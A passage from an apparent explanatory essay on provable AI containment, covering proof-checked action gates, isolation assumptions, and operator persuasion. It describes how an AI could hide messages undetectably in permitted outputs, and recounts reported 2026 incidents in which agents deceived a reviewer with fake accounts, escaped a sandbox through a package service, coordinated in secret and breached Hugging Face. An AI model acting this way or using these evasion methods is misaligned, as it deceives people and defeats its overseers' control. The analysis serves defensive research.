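The statement covers every state with the same view, so the action must be safe whatever the agent cannot see. Requiring at least one s′ prevents another kind of empty proof, in which a tool with no modelled outcomes satisfies the condition automatically. Finding a proof takes time, so Ciliberto and colleagues also give a version that allows a limited number of control steps between the view and the action. During these steps the Airlock itself maintains the contract, for example by ending it before a deadline.

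The policy about approved addresses becomes very simple in this system. A sending tool takes a document d and a recipient r, and adds at most the pair (d, r) to a record of disclosures. If the contract requires every recorded pair to belong to an approved set, the agent has to prove only that

(d, r) ∈ Allowed

Suppose the agent reads a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger. The agent can ask the Airlock to send it, but it would have to prove a false statement, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock does not have to recognise the email as an attack.

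A program such as the PocketFlow loop must decide whether to allow an action, so it can only use rules that it can evaluate. The Airlock only checks proofs, so a contract can include conditions that no algorithm can decide in general. The drawback is that a safe action is blocked if the agent doesn't find a proof for it in time. Ciliberto and colleagues leave measuring this drawback to later work.

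Their main theorem guarantees that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for any sequence of requests and supposed proofs. They checked the mathematics in Lean. The theorem assumes that:

- the proof checker accepts only true statements
- the models cover everything the tools can do
- the control steps preserve C
- the Airlock runs as specified.

Ciliberto and colleagues extend the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the real world by also assuming that the records describe the world correctly and that a compliant record implies real safety. If the model of a payment service omits a fee that the service charges, the agent could exceed the budget even though every proof was correct.

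The software that supports a proof can also contain faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that ran a verified compression program on large numbers of generated inputs and exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. The error did not make Lean accept a false proof, but the Airlock is also a Lean program, and a hostile agent could write the proofs it reads.

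### The isolation assumption

All these guarantees depend on the AI having no way to act on the system except through requests that the Airlock has selected and run. Ciliberto and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

They also consider an agent that can reach the family's mailbox directly and sends the passport to a stranger while an approved tool is running. If the Airlock's record stays the same, it no longer describes the world correctly. If the record changes, either the tool's model left out this outcome and was wrong, or it included the outcome and nobody could have proved that the tool was safe to run. A more cautious model doesn't solve the problem, because allowing for everything a free agent might do would make the Airlock refuse every request.

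Formally, the assumption is a form of noninterference. While a tool is running, the agent's activity must leave the tool, the record and the world unchanged, and their later behaviour must not depend on the agent's internal state. Anything that happens during the call could then also have happened without the agent's activity. Engineers can therefore check each tool once, without knowing which agent will use it.

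Moon and Varshney call their version of the assumption "effect exclusivity". Every effect the agent can have must pass through the typed actions and appear in the model as an event. The theorem does not cover direct calls from Python to the operating system, kernel faults or hardware errors. In formal confinement, the Imp language isolates the finished program but not the AI that wrote it.

| System | Who supplies proofs, and when | What a proof covers | What it assumes about other routes |
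|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Developers, once for each agent | Every event the framework produces | Every effect is a modelled event |
| Formal confinement | The AI, for each program | The program's result | Only the checked program leaves the box |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The agent, for each action | Every state during the action | The agent acts only through the Airlock |

The assumption in the last column is the same containment claim, made about the layer below. A proof about the lower layers, such as the seL4 kernel or Amazon's isolation engine, could support part of that assumption, but only if the proof's own assumptions hold.

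Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or a small virtual machine with no network route, except to the company that runs the model if the contract allows it. Under that exception, everything the agent sees goes to the company, even though every tool call carries a proof.

### Messages hidden in permitted actions

Even with perfect isolation, an AI can use permitted actions to send information. Suppose the network policy allows requests to a weather service, and the AI can ask about any of 32 towns. Its choice of town carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits to anyone who can read the service's logs. In 103 requests, all to a permitted address, it could send Millen's 512-bit encryption key. An AI might also attack an approved service through permitted requests, as agents did in 2026.

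The systems described here can restrict a message's content only as far as someone can express the restriction formally. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the guarantee of a related system, Alignment Contracts, does not cover the meaning of permitted messages.

An operator could add a filter that looks for hidden messages. The theory of steganography, the study of how to conceal messages in ordinary-looking data, explains why this cannot work in general. Let P(x) be the probability of an output x when the AI is behaving normally, and Q(x) its probability when the AI is hiding a message. For any filter,

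|P(the filter rejects) − Q(the filter rejects)| ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

with the sum taken over all possible outputs. If P and Q are the same, the right-hand side is zero. The filter then rejects innocent outputs exactly as often as outputs with hidden messages, however much computing power it has.

A sender can make P and Q the same. Suppose an AI normally chooses at random among four equally good wordings of a reply, numbered 0 to 3. To send a number from 0 to 3, it adds a secret random number from the same range, which it shares with the receiver, and subtracts 4 if the sum is 4 or more. It then uses the wording with the resulting number. Whatever the message is, each wording still appears a quarter of the time, so the filter has nothing to detect. The receiver subtracts the secret number, adds 4 if the result is negative, and recovers the two-bit message.

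Similar methods work when the wordings are not equally likely. How much a sender can hide depends on the entropy of the normal output, which is considerable for a language model because it usually picks its words partly at random.

The argument requires the sender and receiver to share a secret, or some substitute for one, and a filter with access to that secret could decode the message. The sender must also imitate its normal output accurately, because a clumsy attempt would leave statistical traces. A filter may therefore catch many real attempts. But proving that it will catch all of them requires assumptions about what the AI knows and how well it can imitate its normal output, and these systems were designed to avoid assumptions about the AI.

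Restricting outputs works better than inspecting them. If the gate treats the four wordings as equivalent and picks one at random itself, the AI can send information only through its choice of meaning. The limit for a fixed set of replies now applies at each step. If the gate also fixes the timing, N steps with m permitted actions, including "do nothing", carry at most N × log₂ m bits. PocketFlow's limit on steps therefore also limits how much information the agent can send. An agent that can send one fixed request to the weather service, one fixed request to the map service, or nothing has three choices at each step. In 100 steps it can send at most 158 bits, which is less than a 256-bit key. If each request could contain 1,000 bytes of free text, a single request could carry 8,000 bits.

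An agent can also send messages through its proofs, because a true statement usually has many valid proofs and the agent can choose among them. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, both parties can read a log of the accepted proofs, so the agent could use it to send one of them a message. The operator could keep the proofs out of the log, but the parties could not then recheck them.

The programs in formal confinement have the same weakness, since a program that doubles a number could contain an extra variable that spells out a message. The operator can prevent this by running the program inside the boundary and releasing only its result, y. Only one result is correct, so the AI can convey at most one bit, as with factorisation in Christiano's box.

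An operator can also limit what the AI knows. In the travel contract, the agent can ask the Airlock to send the passport to the consulate, but it never sees the passport's contents, so it cannot hide them in a hotel booking, however it encodes its messages.

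## The human operator as a way out

The proofs about agent frameworks establish limits on what software does with an AI's output. Most AI systems also write text for people to read, and a reader may be able to connect a cable, copy a file or add an address to the approved list. The operator is therefore part of the boundary, but none of the isolation proofs models an operator.

A proof that included the operator would need a rule for how the operator reacts. Let h(m, c) be what the operator does after reading message m in circumstances c, such as being tired or alone. The requirement would be:

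h(m, c) ≠ "open the box", for every message m and all circumstances c

A proof that the operator will not release the AI would have to cover every message the AI might send, much as Moon and Varshney's theorem covers every action an AI might choose. They could prove their theorem because the framework's code defines how the framework responds. Nobody has such a definition for a person. Testing cannot supply one either, because there are too many possible messages to try, and a person who remembers one test may respond differently to the next.

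A filter that blocks persuasive messages has the same problem. Suppose the AI reports that its disk is failing and that the day's results will be lost. The report could be true and useful and still lead the operator to plug in a backup drive. The report's effect depends on who reads it and when, so a filter can't predict that effect from the text alone.

A designer could instead assume that the operator might do anything, as Moon and Varshney assume of the AI. Containment then can't be proved if the operator is able to open the box, because the operator might open it. The designer has to trust the operator, remove the operator's ability to open the box, or restrict what the operator reads.

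### The AI-box experiments

Some people who favoured boxing were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it. In 2002 Yudkowsky challenged them to a role-playing game. He acted as the AI in a private text chat, and his opponent acted as the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They talked for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end. He played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. According to the forum post *AI in a box*, both gatekeepers had thought they were unlikely to release the AI, but both did.

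The only rules agreed in advance were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game and says he had followed the AI player's part of it in both:

- the AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world
- the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so a trick does not count
- the gatekeeper must keep talking, but may refuse for any reason or none
- the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story
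- neither player reveals the conversation unless both agree.

Other people have repeated the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning twice, once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. He also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote his own version. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another player describes losing.

The games are evidence that someone who has resolved to refuse can be persuaded through a text chat, since one sincere release is enough to show this. They don't show how often it would happen. Even if each game had only a 22 percent chance of ending in release, two games would both end that way about 5 percent of the time. The gatekeepers were also volunteers, and Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Players report their own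 results, so the published games may not be typical. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

He kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read one and decide that the argument would not have worked on them. Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work outside a game. Releasing the AI cost these gatekeepers $10 or $20, while a real operator might believe that many lives were at stake. The AI player was only human and had a few hours. The rules also don't count some real ways out as a loss for the gatekeeper, such as accepting a blueprint for a dangerous machine or letting the AI send requests to websites.

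### Measurements of AI persuasion

Much better data now exist on how persuasive AI is, though not from people guarding a boxed AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the shifts in opinion with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

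The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI's results in that experiment alone. On the same basis, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.

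In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

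An operator could use this result by limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages, which would also reduce how much data it could send. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so the operator would need other protection.

These results are hard to transfer to an operator because the participants had no instructions to resist, no training and little reason to distrust their partner. Changing an opinion about policy by 13 points is also much easier than getting someone to break a rule they are paid to keep. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points against 7.0, which suggests that knowledge helps a little. Initial opposition gave weak protection, since 48 percent of the people who had opposed the proposal at the start supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the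 various groups of people.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading does little to protect containment, because an operator has to open the box only once. A compulsory delay before opening it might help, but we can't tell from these figures whether a day or a week would be enough.

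### Fake reviewers

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to talk a real person into accepting hostile code during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent was running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but they acted outside their task in 10 of the 122 runs.

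In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student with no role in the test, warned the project's maintainer. The agent responded by altering the code and arguing with Demir, then used a second fake account to support the first. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that one account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for its independent review.

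Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

One failed attempt is little evidence of how often such pressure would succeed. But it shows that current models may try it without instructions, and that a suspicious person with a good test can resist. Demir had a program to test, but an operator would have no way to test an argument that releasing the AI would prevent a disaster.

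Asking the AI about its intentions is not a reliable test either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

### Limiting the answer to n bits

Since nobody can specify which messages are safe to read, an operator can instead make the set of possible messages small enough to check. If every answer is exactly n bits long and arrives at a fixed time, there are at most 2ⁿ possible answers. The requirement is then:

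for each of the 2ⁿ possible answers a, the consequences of receiving a are acceptable

This requires a judgement about consequences, but no assumption about the AI's honesty or intelligence. The judgement is easier if the operator decides in advance what to do after each possible answer and keeps to the plan.

Suppose a laboratory has two compounds and asks an AI which to test first. The answer is 1 bit. If the staff have already established that both compounds are safe to make and test, the most a hostile AI could do is waste their time by choosing the worse one.

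With 16 bits, the AI can choose from a list of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 compounds. The staff must now check that every compound on the list is safe, even those the AI seems unlikely to pick. At one minute each, that would take one person 1,092 hours, or about 27 working weeks. Software could do it faster by applying a safety rule to the whole list, provided the rule is correct.

The check has to cover all the answers together. If the laboratory asks k questions with n-bit answers, the number of possible sequences is

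2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × … × 2ⁿ = 2ᵏⁿ

Checking each answer separately isn't enough, because two compounds may each be safe alone but explode when stored together. Two 16-bit answers allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sequences, and checking each for one minute would take more than 8,000 years. Sixteen yes-or-no questions allow as many sequences as one 16-bit answer. Sixteen 16-bit answers total 256 bits, which Terrisse already expected to be too dangerous.

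Erasing the AI's memory after each question, as Lampson's first rule would require, makes it harder for the AI to build up a message, but it doesn't reduce the number of sequences. Identical copies of an AI may still follow the same plan without communicating, and a copy may learn from the operator's next question what the last copy answered.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this restricted system presents considerable control challenges. Their definition doesn't limit the length of an answer, so an AI confined to n bits is a narrower case. But their worry that a superintelligence could direct the future towards flawed goals still applies if people keep asking questions. For example, an oracle that answers only yes or no could tell the truth whenever someone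 might check, and use its other answers to influence what people do.

The limit also makes the system much less useful to the operator. With an n-bit answer, the system can choose among options that people have already prepared and checked, but it can't explain a new idea.

### Procedures for operators

Organisations that need longer answers have to rely on procedures. A two-person rule requires two operators to agree before anyone opens the box. If each would agree on 1 shift in 100 and their decisions were independent, both would agree on 1 shift in 10,000. But both face the same AI, so an argument that convinces one may also convince the other. If it does so half the time, both will agree on 1 shift in 200.

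An operator who has been convinced may help to persuade the second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, and they note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. The fake reviewers illustrate another risk, since a second approval is worthless if the AI can forge it. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the case led security specialists to warn against relying on one person's judgement. Two real people who check the evidence separately are better than one, but how much better depends on how often the same argument would work on both. Yudkowsky's games provide no evidence on this, since his rules allow only one gatekeeper and leave committees for future variants.

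Another procedure gives the people who read the answers no power to release the AI. The operator's h could then take any value except "open the box", and engineers could enforce this with locks and access tokens. But somebody must still be able to maintain the machine, and a reader can try to persuade that person. This is Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority, applied to people instead of programs. Yudkowsky mentions that a real AI might use a night janitor with a mobile phone, although his game excludes such cases. The AI may not need to be released if a reader who believes its advice builds a machine to its design or takes its message outside.

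The strictest procedure is to let nobody read the AI's answer, so there is no reader to persuade. A program checks the answer against a formal specification, as with proof-checked software, and passes it directly to the machine that will use it. This works only for questions whose acceptable answers someone can define exactly, which excludes most advice about policy, medicine or research. An answer can also satisfy the specification and still do harm that the specification's author did not foresee.

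If the checker keeps rejecting the AI's answers, the operators will also be tempted to read them to find out why. An AI that wanted its answers read could therefore fail the check on purpose. To prevent this, the operators would have to delete every rejected answer unread, including good ones that failed because of a mistake in the specification.

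## The sandbox escapes of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a sandbox through a service it allowed them to contact, without having to persuade an operator. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes both the boundary the company intended and the one it built.

### The intended boundary

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

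Each agent worked in its own container, a sandbox where it could run programs and install software packages but had no direct internet access. The packages came from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access, which was meant only for downloading packages. In most tests, OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

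The boundary therefore allowed an agent to contact only the package service and barred it from communicating with other agents. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox.

### The escape

Agents had been finding the weaknesses since spring. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others soon found such notes and added their own.

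| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left and found notes in the package service | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | A team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Traced an alert to the tests, but let them run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
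| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the flaw that had given agents administrator control. Agents reached the internet through the service again less than 47 hours later.

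On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. The agents then ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events but reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests.

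METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or over 500 an hour. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They did not examine the events of May or check OpenAI's report, so the account of how the problem developed comes from OpenAI alone.

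Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

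### A direct rule and an indirect route

OpenAI's first rule held where its engineers enforced it. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through Artifactory.

Let R be the set of pairs (a, b) in which a can send data directly to b, and let R⁺ also include every pair linked by a chain of such connections. The network controls enforced

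(agent, internet) ∉ R

but containment required

(agent, internet) ∉ R⁺

R contained both (agent, package service) and (package service, internet), so the design made the second condition false before any agent had found a flaw.

Taken literally, the second condition would also forbid an agent to request a package that the service had to fetch. Rushby's scheme for permitted flows is less strict, but the agents' outgoing requests would have satisfied it, because they passed through the package service. What was missing was a specification of the service itself, such as:

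every request the service sends to the internet fetches a package on an approved list

An agent could still encode a message in its choice of packages, just as it could in its choice of towns in a weather request. But it could not have sent commands to Hugging Face unless the list allowed them.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, draws a similar distinction in its analysis of a different case, between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. OpenAI's rule about the package service covered only whether an agent could reach it.

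An operator could avoid relying on the service's code by copying approved packages into the secure network through a data diode. The operator would have to choose the packages in advance, and a malicious package could still enter.

### The package service as a message board

A diode would not have stopped the agents from communicating with one another, because Artifactory stored data that one agent could write and another could read. This made Artifactory a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

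The definition of noninterference exposes this channel in two steps. For two agents A and B, the rule against communication becomes

B(w) = B(w/A), for every sequence w

Let w be "A fetches a new package, then B lists the stored packages". B sees the new package only because A requested it, so the equation fails even when both agents use the service as intended.

METR found that agents discovered one another by noticing the packages that others had fetched. They could then leave messages using only the permissions needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Writing the second rule as an equation and checking the service's normal behaviour against it could have revealed the channel before the agents found it.

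Removing one way of encoding messages left the channel open. In May the agents wrote their notes in files, and after the rebuild in July they put them in directory names. Giving each agent a separate package service, or a package collection that no request could change, would have removed the shared storage, although a shared server might still leak information through timing.

The messages also changed what other agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Nobody can specify which messages would persuade a human operator, but these agents had no need to exchange messages. Noninterference between them would have prevented the persuasion without anyone having to specify which messages are persuasive.

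### What existing proofs would have excluded

| Step | Closest existing result | Effect on this step |
|---|---|---|
| Notes between agents | seL4's information-flow theorem | Excludes it only if the agents do not share a package service |
| Internet requests through the service | Moon and Varshney's method for agent frameworks | Could exclude it if developers applied the method to the service and modelled every request |
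| Administrator control of the service | Contracts like those for Amazon's isolation engine | Could exclude flaws in whatever code the contracts cover |
| Control of the surrounding virtual machine | Amazon's isolation theorem | Does not prevent it, but protects other virtual machines |
| Escape from the service's container to its host | seL4's integrity theorem | Could exclude it if seL4 kept the programs apart |
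| Use of leaked credentials | None | Hugging Face's systems lie outside the boundary |

The first two steps matter most, and the results about kernels and hypervisors do little to prevent them. Those results cover the isolation of programs from one another, but they allow communication through any service the operator has approved. EROS would have accepted a token for the package service, as it would one for a mail service, because the operator had authorised it. Even if OpenAI had run every agent on a verified kernel, the agents could still have escaped through Artifactory.

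A verified kernel would have been more useful on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to get from Artifactory's container to the machine beneath it. From there they took administrator control of a research cluster. They then changed the boundary itself by creating network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. seL4's theorem covers this danger for the partitions it describes, because the program that sets them up destroys itself before anything else runs. A cloud account normally has to remain adjustable, so its operator must also prove who can adjust it.

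### Alerts and assumptions

Well before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had evidence that its assumptions were false. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another team found that agents had taken administrator control. The team repaired the flaw that had allowed this, but the leaders responsible did not recognise the importance of the message board, and the tests resumed two days later.

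Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, having expanded its monitoring after the incident.

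### Anthropic's tests and the DNS incident

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that Anthropic discovered similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. When a test is misconfigured in this way, the intended boundary is not in place, so even a correct proof about that boundary does not apply. Every isolation theorem therefore needs a separate check that the operator has set up the system it describes.

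In September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. A DNS lookup can pass a name to outside servers and bring back a reply, so it moves data in both directions. A specification that lists approved websites but omits name lookups leaves this route open. As with Artifactory, R⁺ has to include supporting services as well as intended destinations.

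### Bad engineering or an insufficient method

One reading of these events is that the sandboxes were badly built. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis from a long-running security-monitoring group, argues that the lessons are old, such as isolating whatever executes code and protecting credentials. On this view, the agents used familiar methods with new speed and independence. OpenAI's own account strongly supports this reading. Many agents shared one credential, staff let a suspicious test continue, and, as Green points out, the rebuilt service ran on a Linux kernel with a flaw that had been public for weeks.

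Green asks whether even a well-built sandbox would be enough. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left one another instructions that changed the recipients' behaviour. Email and shared documents could carry such instructions between personal assistants, which would make possible a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. Isolating each assistant would not prevent this, because people want their assistants to read email.

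Evidence also suggests that ordinary isolation products are too complicated for the task. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who set GPT 5.6-Cyber against a standard virtual machine and concluded that it cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Even an innocuous feature such as a display gave the agent more code to attack. This supports the case for small, verified products like Amazon's engine over large, unverified ones.

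The engineering reading is right about the individual faults, each of which had a known remedy, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect the next sandbox to hold. Repairs to the package service lasted less than two days, and the DNS incident came within weeks of OpenAI's announcement of stronger network controls. The message board and the indirect route to the internet also came from the service's design, so correcting only coding errors would have left the message board in place and might have left the indirect route. Proof can deal with coding errors that nobody has found, but Green's worm would still need a different remedy because it travels through permitted flows.

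### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and required workloads to run in small virtual machines. It also began requiring two separate layers of network control for high-risk code.

The most important change is to the rule, which now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access and so replaces R with R⁺. OpenAI still allows them a cached internet service when a task needs one. If agents share that cache and their requests change its contents, the equation for B fails again. OpenAI does not say whether each agent will have its own cache.

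OpenAI plans to test these controls continuously with automated attacks by its own models. These tests are not proofs, but running them continuously has an advantage over a single proof, because engineers change a working network all the time and a proof covers only the configuration it was written for.

OpenAI relies on detection for the faults that remain. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before they must pause the work, so the whole process could take an hour. On 11 July, stolen credentials appeared on the message board only 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, so an alert raised at the upload might have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI is also developing automatic shutdown for cases where staff do not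 respond.

OpenAI found that its production instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied at Hugging Face, about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked it would still have done so, and one agent was enough to find the credentials.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown with the agents' access. Expected damage is likelihood multiplied by damage, so a hundredfold rise in damage outweighs a tenfold fall in likelihood. Containment is attractive because it can limit the damage even when an agent tries to cause harm.

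### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) responds to the incidents by moving the program that checks an agent's requests out of the agent's reach. This Airlock is different from the proof-checking Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which the processor and its firmware protect virtual machines from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

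The agent runs in one protected virtual machine and the checking program in another. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. Its only outside connections are a channel for network requests and a file system, and the second machine serves both. When the agent asks to contact a server:

1. the request passes through memory that only the two machines share
2. the second machine compares the destination with the user's policy
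3. if the policy allows the request, the second machine adds any password it needs, makes the connection and logs it.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls everything in its own virtual machine, including the kernel. They claim the agent still cannot change the policy, read the stored passwords or alter the log. Their design improves on those that keep the agent and its supervisor in one virtual machine, where an agent that takes over the kernel can also take over the supervisor.

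These guarantees depend on a large trusted base, which includes the hardware, the team's modified firmware, and the entire second virtual machine, including its operating-system kernel and the code that interprets the agent's requests. The team lists an architecture, a communication mechanism and a working prototype as its contributions, but does not list a machine-checked proof.

The prototype shows that the design is practical for some uses. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file-system performance fell by less than 15 percent. Network throughput fell by 51 to 70 percent compared with running both programs in one virtual machine, but the team expects this drop to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

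Airlock would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's incident. If the policy had allowed requests to the package service, the second machine would have passed them on, and the agents could have left notes or attacked the service as before. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised remote services. They also do not claim to remove every covert channel. An agent's machine still has to contact the host for some hardware operations, and it could encode data in the values or timing of those operations if the host were cooperating.

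Developers could verify the checking program with Moon and Varshney's method and use Airlock's separate machine to provide much of the isolation that their theorem assumes. The developers would still need a specification for every service on the approved list.

### Safety cases for containment

Operators can also use a safety case to combine proofs with weaker evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers in safety-critical industries have long used them.

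That definition starts too late to cover OpenAI's incident, because the main model was an internal prototype that the company never planned to release. In an earlier, broader set of sketches, Anthropic suggested that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from either training or deploying a system. Anthropic also thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible.

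A safety case for containment could start with separate claims, for example that virtual machines stay isolated, that the package service sends only approved requests, and that staff have configured both correctly. If n claims together imply containment, and claim i is false with probability pᵢ, then

P(escape) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose the chance that isolation fails is 1 percent and the chance that the package service can be misused is 10 percent. The chance of at least one of these is at most 11 percent, even if they tend to happen together. A perfect proof of isolation would reduce that limit only to 10 percent, so the operator should examine the package service first.

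The probabilities are hard to estimate accurately. A proof can make one of them very small, apart from the chance that its assumptions are wrong. For the package service, OpenAI had mainly its own tests, and tests that find no escape route only roughly indicate how likely a more capable agent is to find one.

Writing down the claims would be useful even without the numbers, because staff could agree in advance which observations would require them to stop a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw agents exchanging messages. If a safety case had included the claim "agents in separate sandboxes cannot communicate", that observation alone would have been enough to end the test.

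## A theorem against provable containment and a programme for it

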